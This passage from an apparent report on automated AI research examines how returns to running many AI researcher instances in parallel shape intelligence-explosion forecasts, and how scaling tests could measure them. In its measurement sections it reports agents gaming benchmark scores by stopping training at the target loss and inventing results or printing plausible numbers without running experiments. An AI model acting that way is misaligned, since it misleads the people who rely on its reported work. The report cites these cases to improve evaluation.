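This argument fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, since the number of near-frontier experiments would then stay the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but that algorithmic progress didn't slow. That is good evidence against a σ near 0 for near-frontier experiments, though the growing number of researchers could have hidden the effects of a milder shortage.

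Josephson argues in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. Small experiments may therefore produce many improvements while missing the most valuable ones. Some improvements may help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising capabilities once they outgrow the available training compute. Extra instances could then keep finding better algorithms without making the next model more capable.

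### Doubling instances, compute and both

An organization can distinguish the effects of a compute shortage from losses caused by running instances in parallel by comparing its normal rate of progress with the rate under three alternatives: double the instances, double the experiment compute, and double both. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. This experiment is cheaper with AI labor than with human researchers, and asking managers to estimate the three results is cheaper still.

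Suppose three laboratories each gain only 15% from doubling their instances:

| Cause of the low return | Twice the instances | Twice the compute | Twice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of compute only | +15% | +74% | +100% |
| Parallel losses only | +15% | 0% | +15% |
| Both | +15% | +32% | +52% |

The first laboratory should buy chips or move some from running instances to running experiments. The second has enough compute and should look for duplicated work, sequential steps and coordination problems. The third has both problems. If doubling both inputs less than doubles progress, the shortfall is a parallel loss. Doubling both inputs multiplies progress by 2^λ, so λ is 1 for the first laboratory, 0.2 for the second and 0.6 for the third. If only instances were added, λ would appear to be 0.2 for all three.

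The new instances need their own chips. If they run on chips taken from experiments, the test reduces experiment compute while it adds researchers. Experiments also have to stay the same size, or the extra compute may go to larger experiments instead of more of them. The test also requires that nothing else be in short supply. If people have to approve every experiment and the number of approvers doesn't double too, approval delays will look like a loss from running more instances in parallel.

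The three results also give a rough idea of σ. If σ is 1, the factor for doubling both inputs equals the product of the two separate factors, as in the third laboratory, where 1.15 × 1.32 is 1.52. A larger combined factor means the inputs are complements, and a smaller one means they are substitutes. But doubling is a weak test. With equal weights and λ = 0.7, the product is 1.50 at σ = 0.5 and 1.69 at σ = 2, compared with a combined factor of 1.62, so a small measurement error could reverse the answer. Tenfold increases separate the cases more clearly, with products of 2.3 and 7.8 compared with a combined factor of 5.0.

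## Judging forecasts with very large numbers of AI researchers

Forecasts of automated AI research often assume hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, or even millions. No company has ever had that many people working on AI, so a forecaster who takes λ from human teams has to assume that it holds for far larger numbers. Suppose a company replaces 2,000 researchers with a million instances that each do the work of one of them. If λ is 0.7 at every size, research goes 77 times as fast. If λ is 0.7 up to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 beyond that, it goes only 8.5 times as fast. A company that has never had more than 4,000 researchers can't tell from its own data which of these is the case.

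*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that Jones's formula probably misleads when forecasters apply it far outside the range of past data, partly because researchers can do only so much work in parallel.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), compare three imaginary companies:

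| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work on AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

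NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people. All three companies have the same total compute and differ only in their labor.

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, which would mean that NormalCorp's labor makes algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast as SlowCorp's. Like the previous step, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by 50, but it multiplies staff by 50 rather than 5 and also improves the quality of the researchers. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

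The argument assumes that adding labor helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt defends this assumption by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and whose AI researchers are only as good as the median human one. To them, a human AI company would look like AutomatedCorp. If they concluded that faster and better researchers would hardly help, the reader's judgment of SlowCorp would imply that they were wrong. Anyone who draws the same conclusion about AI needs a reason to think that human research, unlike the aliens', has reached the point where more labor stops helping.

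Greenblatt discusses several possible reasons. People need time to get started, so they may do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week, and he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. Losing the best researchers may also hurt a company more than gaining extra ones helps. Or companies may already have the right balance of labor and compute, like a wheat farmer who would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much.

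Greenblatt doubts that balance matters much, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Companies also can't hire much faster employees at any salary. A reader replied that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models had not grown in the same way. This is the compute argument from the previous section.

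### Allowing for a growing penalty

The fivefold and 50-fold increases in staff differ because Greenblatt expects parallel losses to grow with the size of the company. He describes the allowance as roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000:

(4,000 / 800)^0.7 = 5^0.7 = 3.1

(200,000 / 4,000)^0.3 = 50^0.3 = 3.2

The two increases have almost the same effect. Over the whole range, multiplying the staff by 250 has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in speed, which gives an average λ of 0.42.

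A simple calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the value of 0.3. Suppose labor and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, so that progress rises with the square root of labor when compute is fixed. Labor here means the researchers' speed times their number raised to the power λ. Ignoring differences in quality, AutomatedCorp compares with NormalCorp as follows:

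| λ above 4,000 researchers | Speed-equivalent of 50 times the researchers | Progress when they are also 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.1 times |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 12.7 times |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 27.8 times |

Even if the extra 196,000 researchers contributed nothing, progress would be 7 times as fast. The forecast therefore depends more on speed than on the number of copies. At λ = 0.3, halving the number of copies lowers the speedup from 12.7 to 11.5, while halving their speed lowers it to 9.0.

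Besides faster thinking, Greenblatt's 50-fold speed includes a factor of three because AI researchers work around the clock, and a further allowance for better coordination and for handing easy work to weaker models. A forecaster who uses this figure and also chooses a higher λ because copies are easy to coordinate would count the same advantage twice.

The thought experiment also assumes that developers have stopped copies from thinking alike. The evidence on repeated ideas described earlier suggests they haven't yet, so a forecast for the first automated researchers may need a lower λ than Greenblatt's.

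### Objections to the comparison

In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader objected that AI companies have adapted their methods to the labor and compute they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and its researchers wouldn't know how to use them. It couldn't finish an ordinary large training run, which takes more than a week. Research compute has changed enormously since 2012, but gradually enough for methods to adapt. If SlowCorp had always had few researchers and plenty of chips, it would have automated more of its experiments and found ways to train large models in a day. The reader still expected this adapted SlowCorp to progress more slowly than NormalCorp but couldn't guess by how much.

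Greenblatt asks readers in his post to ignore the difficulty of spreading a training run over more chips. In reply to a similar objection, he suggested imagining that SlowCorp has 10 million chips, each 50 times as fast. This removes the problem with training runs, but SlowCorp's other methods would still be unsuited to its resources. SlowCorp's disadvantage may therefore make labor seem more important than it is, which weakens the case for a speedup of at least 10. But the objection doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would be slow, and the reader who raised it thought AutomatedCorp would have more than enough working time to adapt its methods.

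Another reader expected a lot of duplication. A thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and the difficulty of managing the groups might grow faster than their number. The reader thought a 10-fold speedup was more likely than a 20-fold one. The reply was that even at λ = 0.4, 50 times as many workers have the same effect as a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times as fast.

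If one group finds one insight and a thousand groups find 20, as in the duplication example, λ is 0.43, which is less pessimistic than Greenblatt's 0.3. The example becomes much more pessimistic if those 20 insights are all that anyone could reach with the available tools and results, because a second thousand groups would then add nothing.

Some readers thought that progress often has to wait for a new concept, and that many researchers can't share the work of finding one. One expected a familiar pattern in which a fundamental insight brings rapid advances, followed by a long period of small improvements. Another asked how a population of AI agents would notice something none of them was thinking of, and suspected that AI training develops the ability to change perspective much less than human learning does.

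Greenblatt replied that these problems slow down human researchers too. If the AI researchers are as good as the best people, he saw no reason why they should find it harder to come up with new concepts. They might do better, because they can reproduce their work more easily and are more willing to run experiments on their own methods. But he conceded that AI might take over all research while still being less flexible than people, compensating with speed and knowledge. New concepts would then be a bigger obstacle for AI than for people, at least until further research made it more flexible.

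Another objection is that researchers learn which experiments are worth running largely by running them. One reader compared an AI workforce to a larger staff with more time to think between experiments, and doubted that the extra thinking would improve the experiments much. NormalCorp has 2,500 chip-years of compute for each year of a researcher's work, while AutomatedCorp has only one chip-year.

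Better software would make up for part of this. Greenblatt imagines that AutomatedCorp could train a model roughly as useful as GPT-4 with about 15,000 chip-hours. If a fifth of the company's compute runs the AI researchers and the rest goes to experiments, each researcher could train about 23 such models per calendar year, or one for every two years of its own working time. The researchers can also learn from each other's experiments, though keeping up with the work of about 200,000 colleagues takes time.

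### A ceiling on useful research effort

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to the power law itself. With any λ above 0, the formula implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, the head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Yet if 1,000 engineers need a year to double productivity, a λ of 0.5 implies that 2.8 trillion engineers could do it in ten minutes.

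Extra chips can't remove the problem by letting researchers try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure vastly larger than the observable universe.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at the same time without stopping production. So would Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. In his model, the scarcer of two things limits useful research:

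effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the amount that parallelization technology can absorb)

Suppose 1,000 researchers produce one unit of progress a year, λ is 0.5, and the available technology can absorb the work of 20,000 researchers:

| Researchers | Progress under the power law | Progress with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 20,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
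| 100,000 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 4.5 |

The two columns agree up to 20,000 researchers, so data from smaller teams can't show where the ceiling is. Beyond that point, more researchers help only if the technology improves too. Technology that could make use of 40,000 researchers would raise progress from 4.5 to 6.3 units a year, while another million researchers with the old technology would add nothing. In practice, output would probably level off gradually rather than stop rising at an exact number of researchers.

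Trammell's ceiling resembles the limit in Amdahl's law, which applies to a project with a fixed amount of sequential work. But Trammell's ceiling applies to a whole field, and it rises as the technology improves. Improving the technology is also research, however, so the same ceiling limits it.

### Three possible outcomes

Whether the ceiling prevents an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves itself, depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

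1. The technology improves at least as quickly as research input grows. The ceiling never matters, and the usual models still apply.
2. The technology improves more slowly than research input grows but faster than the general level of technology. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
3. The technology improves only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

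A toy model shows how much these cases can differ. In the model, each new generation of AI software takes twice as much research as the last and lets the developer run three times as many AI researchers. The first generation takes a year, and the number of researchers starts at the ceiling. Below the ceiling, λ is 1, so only the ceiling can cause a slowdown.

| Case | Growth of the ceiling per generation | Duration of the tenth generation | Total for ten generations |
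|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 9 days | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 2.5 times | 7 weeks | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 2 times | 1 year | 10 years |

Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers to bring a one-time improvement in parallel work, which would raise the ceiling at the start. If the ceiling starts at ten times the number of AI researchers, generations in the third case get shorter until the seventh, when the researchers reach the ceiling. Every generation from then on takes about five weeks, so progress has become ten times as fast but no longer accelerates. In the second case, the ceiling starts to matter only at the fourteenth generation, which takes about two days, so it would make little practical difference.

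Evidence that AI software has improved faster than research input has grown therefore can't settle whether an explosion will happen. Slower improvement would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model, but with faster improvement the outcome still depends on how much research it takes to raise the ceiling. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied this, and he proposes experiments with growing populations of AI agents.

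The ceiling limits only what a developer can gain from more researchers. Progress can still accelerate if each AI researcher becomes more capable. AI models presumably won't leave a company to start a competitor, and according to some growth models, that could greatly help technological progress. The ceiling also doesn't stop an economy from growing by building more robots and factories.

Tom Davidson has criticized Trammell's model. One commentator who finds the model persuasive agrees with Davidson's criticisms when it is used to predict when AI will reach a given level, but not when it is used to predict how fast progress will go afterwards. This distinction makes some sense, because until AI takes over research, the number of researchers grows slowly enough for the tools to keep up, as Trammell thinks they have in the past. Afterwards, the number could grow much faster.

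Davidson's earlier argument for running fewer copies at higher speed also suggests a way to partly avoid the ceiling. A developer that could run a million AI researchers at human speed might instead run 20,000 at 50 times human speed. That number doesn't exceed the ceiling in the example, and each researcher would do sequential thinking much faster. They would still have to wait for experiments, so their output wouldn't rise by the full 50 times.

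### When a lower λ stops the acceleration

The exponent λ also helps determine whether automated research accelerates at all. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) avoids choosing a value for λ by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. If research effort doubles every nine months, for example, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so the return to research, r, is 1.5. That ratio already includes past losses from working in parallel.

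The later simulation by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought shows what r consists of:

r = λ × α / β

Here α is the weight of research labor relative to compute, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The median assumptions correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2, and progress accelerates. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.8, and progress slows down after the initial speedup. With these values of α and β, progress accelerates only if λ is above 0.5.

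Crossing that line has a gradual effect. In the model, each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β − λα), which is 0.97 at λ = 0.6 and 1.04 at λ = 0.4. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, the next doubling takes 29% less time than the first at λ = 0.6 and 41% more at λ = 0.4. Returns also fall in the simulation as software approaches its physical limits, so even the accelerating case eventually slows down.

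Whether a forecaster should lower λ without changing β depends on the reason for lowering it. Past growth is evidence about r, so if λ has always been 0.4, β must have been about 0.17 instead of 0.25. In that case r is still 1.2, and progress still accelerates, but more gradually.

A lower λ would also make the initial speedup smaller. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. With fixed compute and λ = 0.6, the increase in researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, and their higher speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of 15. At λ = 0.4, the increase in researchers multiplies it by only 2.0, and the total falls to 11.

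The result is different if λ was 0.6 for the human teams in the data but falls to 0.4 with many more copies. The history then still supports a β of 0.25, and r does fall to 0.8. The same value of λ can therefore mean acceleration or deceleration, depending on whether λ was always that low or fell because researchers were added.

Davidson and Houlden didn't test for such a fall when they estimated r. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to 4 to account for better capabilities and for improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 1.2 because compute and the scale of hardware would stop growing and because returns tend to worsen over time. None of these adjustments concerns the number of AI researchers, which could become very large. In one of their illustrations, a millionfold gain in effective compute takes a developer from 30,000 AI researchers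 at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times.

With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in the number of copies alone makes progress 7.9 times as fast. If the available tools can support only a million copies, the same increase makes progress only 2.9 times as fast. Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that software progress would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years. A limit on usable copies would probably lower the 20% estimate more, because ten years of progress would involve far more copies than three.

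### Easily divided work gets used up first

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a reason to expect λ to fall as research effort grows. Researchers do the easily divided tasks first, so the remaining tasks are harder to do in parallel.

Suppose the first 1,000 instances at a company can work on separate experiments and add one unit of output each. The next 9,000 have to work on tasks that partly depend on one another, so they add half a unit each. Another 90,000 can do little independently and add a twentieth of a unit each. Output rises from 1,000 to 5,500 and then to 10,000 units. The first tenfold increase in instances corresponds to a λ of 0.74, and the second to only 0.26. A forecaster who measured λ over the first increase and assumed it would stay the same over the second would predict about 30,000 units, three times the actual output.

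A team can also run short of work to do in parallel without adding instances. It can test a hundred known training methods at the same time, but once it has the results, the next step may be a single large run that combines the best ones. However, a discovery can raise many new questions that researchers can study separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point therefore applies most strongly when the number of researchers rises faster than discoveries create new work for them.

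### Questions to ask about a forecast

Forecasts can differ widely because they answer different questions. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy where fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, or explosive growth, within six years. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. The two results are compatible because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, while the calculation uses existing data.

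These questions help with comparing such forecasts:

- How many researchers does the forecast involve, and how large were the teams that λ came from? If the forecast goes far beyond them, repeat the calculation with a lower λ, such as 0.3, for the additional researchers.
- How much of the speedup comes from the number of copies, and how much from their speed? A low λ reduces only the part that comes from the number. For the part that comes from speed, ask how long experiments take to run.
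- How short does the fastest doubling of software get? If it takes two days, researchers have to be able to design, run and learn from the necessary experiments in two days.
- Is there a limit to how many researchers the company can use at once? If so, ask how high it starts and how quickly better tools raise it. If not, find out how the result changes with a limit of ten times the largest team in the data.
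- If the forecaster changed λ, did β change in proportion? If not, ask why λ should differ from its past value.
- Does the forecast count anything twice? Better coordination may already be part of the assumed speed, and a shortage of compute may already be part of λ.
- Do the copies think differently enough to find different ideas? If the forecast takes this for granted, it describes a later stage of AI development than the first automated researchers.

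## Measuring what an additional instance contributes

An organization that already runs AI researchers can measure directly how much additional instances contribute, instead of using a λ estimated from human research. In a scaling test, teams of different sizes work on the same research problem for the same length of time, and the organization compares their progress.

### How to run a scaling test

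1. Pick a research problem, a starting point and a score that a program can calculate.
2. Choose team sizes that double, such as 8, 16, 32 and 64 instances, and give them all the same model, instructions and tools.
3. Give every team the same wall-clock time and every instance the same number of chips for experiments.
4. Record the tokens and experiment compute each team uses, and the time of every new best score.
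5. Repeat each team size several times.
6. Check the final results with a test that the instances have never seen.

One candidate problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI, and listed what makes a problem suitable for such measurements. The problem should resemble frontier AI research, improve in regular steps and take few resources to check. The agents shouldn't have trained on it, and they shouldn't know any solutions found after the starting point.

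Choosing which record to start from involves a trade-off. If the agents start from an old record, they may have read about later ones, and METR found signs of this in runs that began at record 12. If they start from a recent record, earlier agents may already have made the improvements that agents find most easily. METR began its main runs at record 78, from March 2026, which included some improvements by AI.

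Random variation in the scores can also make a team look better than it is. In METR's runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR reran them. This error grows with team size. Suppose each instance submits ten programs and none is a real improvement. The best score among eight instances will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the starting point by luck alone, and the best among 64 instances about 3.1. Teams that discover nothing would then appear to have a λ of 0.12. Rerunning the winning program many times and counting only the new scores removes this error.

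Instances may also raise the score in ways that are useless outside the test. For example, some of METR's agents stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe a research system at Meta with stronger protection. Its agents train models on 80% of the labeled data. Scores on another 10% guide the search, but the agents never see its answers. The system uses the last 10% only to choose the final result, which is then tested separately.

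### Local exponents

Suppose a scaling test gives these results, with progress in any convenient unit:

| Instances | Progress | Local exponent | Progress per added instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | | |
| 16 | 15 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 18 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 19 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The local exponent is the value of λ for a single doubling:

local exponent = log₂(progress of the larger team / progress of the smaller team)

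A single power law fitted to all four results has an exponent of 0.30, which doesn't show that the local exponent declines. This fit predicts progress of about 25 with 128 instances. Extrapolating with the last local exponent gives only 20, and even that is too high if the exponent keeps falling.

Local exponents need many repetitions because each one depends on a small difference. If progress varies by 10% from run to run, four runs of each team size leave a margin of error of about 0.20, so the exponent of 0.08 could really be as high as 0.28. Reducing the margin to 0.10 takes 16 runs of each size. Comparing only the smallest and largest teams takes fewer runs. Four of each would give the average exponent between 8 and 64 instances to within 0.07, but wouldn't show where in that range the returns fall.

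### When the problem runs out of improvements

Progress also slows when the remaining improvements are harder to find. Larger teams reach the harder ones sooner, so the local exponents in the table combine this effect with the losses from working in parallel. Trammell warns that experiments need careful design to separate the two.

An organization can separate them by letting the smallest team continue until it has used as many instance-days as the largest. Suppose the results in the table above come from one-day runs, and the eight instances then continue on their own. Here are two possible outcomes:

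| Time worked by eight instances | Progress if the problem is running out | Progress if parallel losses matter too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 10 |
| 2 days | 15 | 16 |
| 4 days | 18 | 22 |
| 8 days | 19 | 28 |

In the middle column, eight instances make exactly as much progress in two, four and eight days as 16, 32 and 64 instances make in one day. The larger teams lost nothing by working in parallel, so λ is 1, and the decline in what each additional instance contributes comes entirely from the problem itself.

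In the right-hand column, the eight instances reach a progress of 19 after about 2.8 days. The 64 instances needed one day, so eight times as many instances have a speed-equivalent of 2.8. The same calculation across the team sizes gives local exponents of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, compared with 0.58, 0.26 and 0.08 in the first table. The higher values are better estimates of λ because they compare teams that have reached the same score and so faced about the same difficulty. To make this comparison possible, the organization should record the time of every new best score.

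A small team may also stall for reasons that have nothing to do with the problem. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a long run in which the agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, they made no tool calls but kept using tokens. An organization that measured only the score might conclude that no improvements were left.

One model can also run out of improvements it is able to find while others still make progress. METR compares this to picking apples: an agent that can reach only the low branches soon runs out of apples, even if more copies of it help pick. That would explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the program from record 78 by about 1.5%, and by July the official record was ahead of that result. To check for this limit, an organization can give the stalled program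 to a different model or a human expert. If they soon improve it, buying more copies of the first model was a mistake.

### Trammell's two proposals

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results could show the team size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools change that size. That amount is the number missing from his model of a ceiling on useful research effort.

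METR's results suggest that a recent speedrun record would be a difficult starting point. In runs that lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000 each, the best agents cut an 86-second training run by about one second, or 1% to 1.5%. Differences between team sizes could be even smaller. A less optimized problem would give clearer results, if the models haven't already learned the solutions.

In the paper behind his report, Trammell also proposes studying whether the speedrun's past improvements were separable. If two improvements each save 3% of the training time on their own and almost 6% together, two researchers could have found them at the same time. If the second saves nothing without the first, researchers probably had to find them in order.

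The data for this study are public. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) classified 77 of the records by how original each idea was, using the accompanying code changes and descriptions. These records form 2,926 pairs, and ten two-minute runs for each pair would take nearly 1,000 hours on eight chips. Early versions of the code run more slowly and would take longer. Some late changes also won't work in early code without rewriting.

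Even if two improvements are separable, a contributor may have thought of one only after reading about the other. The runs wouldn't reveal this dependence, so the study would probably overestimate how much of the work researchers could have done in parallel.

### AgentRxiv

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, ran an early experiment with several automated laboratories, each a group of agents that read the literature, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The small model GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 70.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the laboratories looked for ways of prompting it that would raise this. They could read their own and each other's papers in a shared archive.

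| Setup | Papers | Best accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, no access to its earlier papers | 40 | About 74% | |
| One laboratory, with access | 40 | 78.2% | $92 |
| Three laboratories that shared their papers | 120 | 79.8% | $280 |

Three laboratories together gained 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for one alone, which suggests a λ of only 0.17. All took roughly the same time, between 42 and 64 hours.

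The time needed to reach a given score suggests a much higher value. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, and the single laboratory reached it after 23. If seven is the count per laboratory, the three had written about 21 papers in total and had lost almost nothing by working in parallel. They may then have reached the limit of what prompting could do for such a small model.

The experiment is too small to support either value. The 1.6-point difference between 78.2% and 79.8% is eight mathematics problems, and the three-laboratory setup ran only once. Schmidgall and Moor also chose the best techniques using the same problems they used to report accuracy, and three laboratories had three times as many chances of a lucky score. Three more runs with a single laboratory averaged 77.4%, while the three parallel laboratories averaged 78.7%.

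Agents sometimes invented results or wrote code that printed plausible numbers without running the experiment, so people had to check the code and output by hand before reporting an accuracy. A test with hundreds of instances would need an automatic way to catch fabricated results.

### Autoresearch on one chip and on sixteen

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a program in which one agent improves the training code of a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes on one chip and keeps the change if the validation loss (the prediction error on text outside the training data) falls. One overnight run completed 126 experiments, according to VentureBeat. Karpathy said the next step was for many agents to collaborate, like a research community instead of a single PhD student (Fortune, 2026).

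SkyPilot, a vendor whose software manages computing jobs, gave one Claude Code agent 16 chips. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and reduced the loss by 2.9%. SkyPilot reports that this was nine times as fast as working on one chip.

The ninefold speedup comes from a simulated comparison, since nobody ran the single-chip version for the 72 hours it would supposedly have needed. It matches the ratio of experiments per hour, which was about 90 with sixteen chips and would be about 10 with one. An agent with one chip might have needed fewer experiments, because it could learn from each result before choosing the next. SkyPilot argues it might have needed more. With 16 chips, the agent could test six model widths at once and see a trend it might have missed by trying one width and moving on.

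There were also two types of chip. The faster type completed about 9% more training steps in five minutes and lowered the loss of identical programs by about 0.005. The loss fell by only 0.003 in total after the first 420 experiments, so some of that progress may have come from testing on faster chips. The agent noticed the difference itself and began trying ideas on the slower chips and confirming the best ones on the faster chips.

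Most of the improvement came early:

| Experiments | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| First 200 | 0.022 |
| Next 220 | 0.004 |
| Next 140 | 0.002 |
| Next 140 | 0.001 |

The last 210 experiments improved the loss by less than 0.0001 each. A scaling test on this problem would therefore find a low exponent for large teams even if they lost nothing by working in parallel. Red Hat (2026), another vendor, reports a 2.3% improvement from 198 autoresearch experiments, close to the 2.2% that SkyPilot's agent achieved after about 200. The number of experiments may matter more than how many run at once, though the two runs used different setups and their results could agree by chance.

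SkyPilot's run says nothing about additional researchers, because it used one agent throughout. It measured the return on experiment compute.

### Tests with teams of research agents

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) compared autoresearch, which uses a single agent, with a team in which three agents analyze results and propose experiments and six run them. The team's agents criticize one another's proposals on a shared forum before running any experiments. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a loss that took the single agent 65. When both continued from the team's best program, the team found seven more improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments.

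These results suggest that additional agents can make better use of scarce experiment compute. They don't show the agents' overall value, because Gao and colleagues matched the number of experiments but not the number of tokens. Token use was also unequal in Kim and colleagues' study of agent teams. On 24 biomedical tasks, the team ranked higher than 74% of public human entries on average and the single agent higher than 66%, but the standard errors were 6 and 7 points.

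*ENPIRE* (2026) comes closer to a scaling test because it varies the number of agents. Each agent controls one robot and tries a way of training it, and agents copy or combine one another's successful code. Larger teams of agents found a training method with a high success rate in much less wall-clock time. Measuring the time to a fixed result is a good way to avoid confusing losses from working in parallel with rising research difficulty. But each additional agent came with another robot, so the experiment measures the combined effect of adding agents and equipment.

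*AReaL-RSI* (2026) keeps the number of agents fixed at four and compares three setups: agents that work independently, agents that share their experience, and agents that share their experience and have specialized roles. An organization could run all three setups at each team size in a scaling test to see whether sharing raises λ or only raises every team's output by the same percentage.

In *Stateless Language Agents*, letting parallel workers interfere with one another did more than ten times as much harm in a full run as in a continuation of 100 million tokens. A short pilot can therefore make a large team look better than it would be over a whole project. The same experiments reduced the role of luck by resuming different versions of the system from identical saved states. An organization can do this in a scaling test by saving a project halfway through and continuing it with 8, 16,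 32 and 64 instances.

### Why company-wide totals don't answer the question

Companies that run many agents publish figures that look like results of a scaling test. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one platform, but no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Two studies from 2026, one by He and colleagues and one by Demirer and colleagues, found that the amount of code rose faster than the amount of reviewed or released work.

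Estimates of the effect differ depending on what people count, and none of the following measures research progress. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

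Even a perfect measure of progress wouldn't isolate the effect of more instances, because other things change at the same time. Suppose a company increases its instances tenfold in a year and progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. If nothing else changed, λ is 0.18. But if the company also bought more chips, and those alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, the additional instances contributed nothing. If research instead became harder, so that the old team would have made only 60% of its former progress, the additional instances made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without them, and λ is 0.40.

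Better models cause a similar problem. A company usually runs more agents because a new model has made them more useful, so the number and quality of its agents rise together. Managers also give more instances to the projects where they expect them to help most, so the measured return is higher than it would be on other projects. A count of concurrent agents also includes those that are waiting, repeating each other's work or answering simple questions.

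A company could learn much more by running the doubling test described earlier on randomly chosen projects and comparing them with similar projects in the same month. Both groups would need the same model and the same number of chips per instance.

### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could share without revealing how their models work:

| Data requested | What it would help to estimate |
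|---|---|
| Training compute of models released after 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
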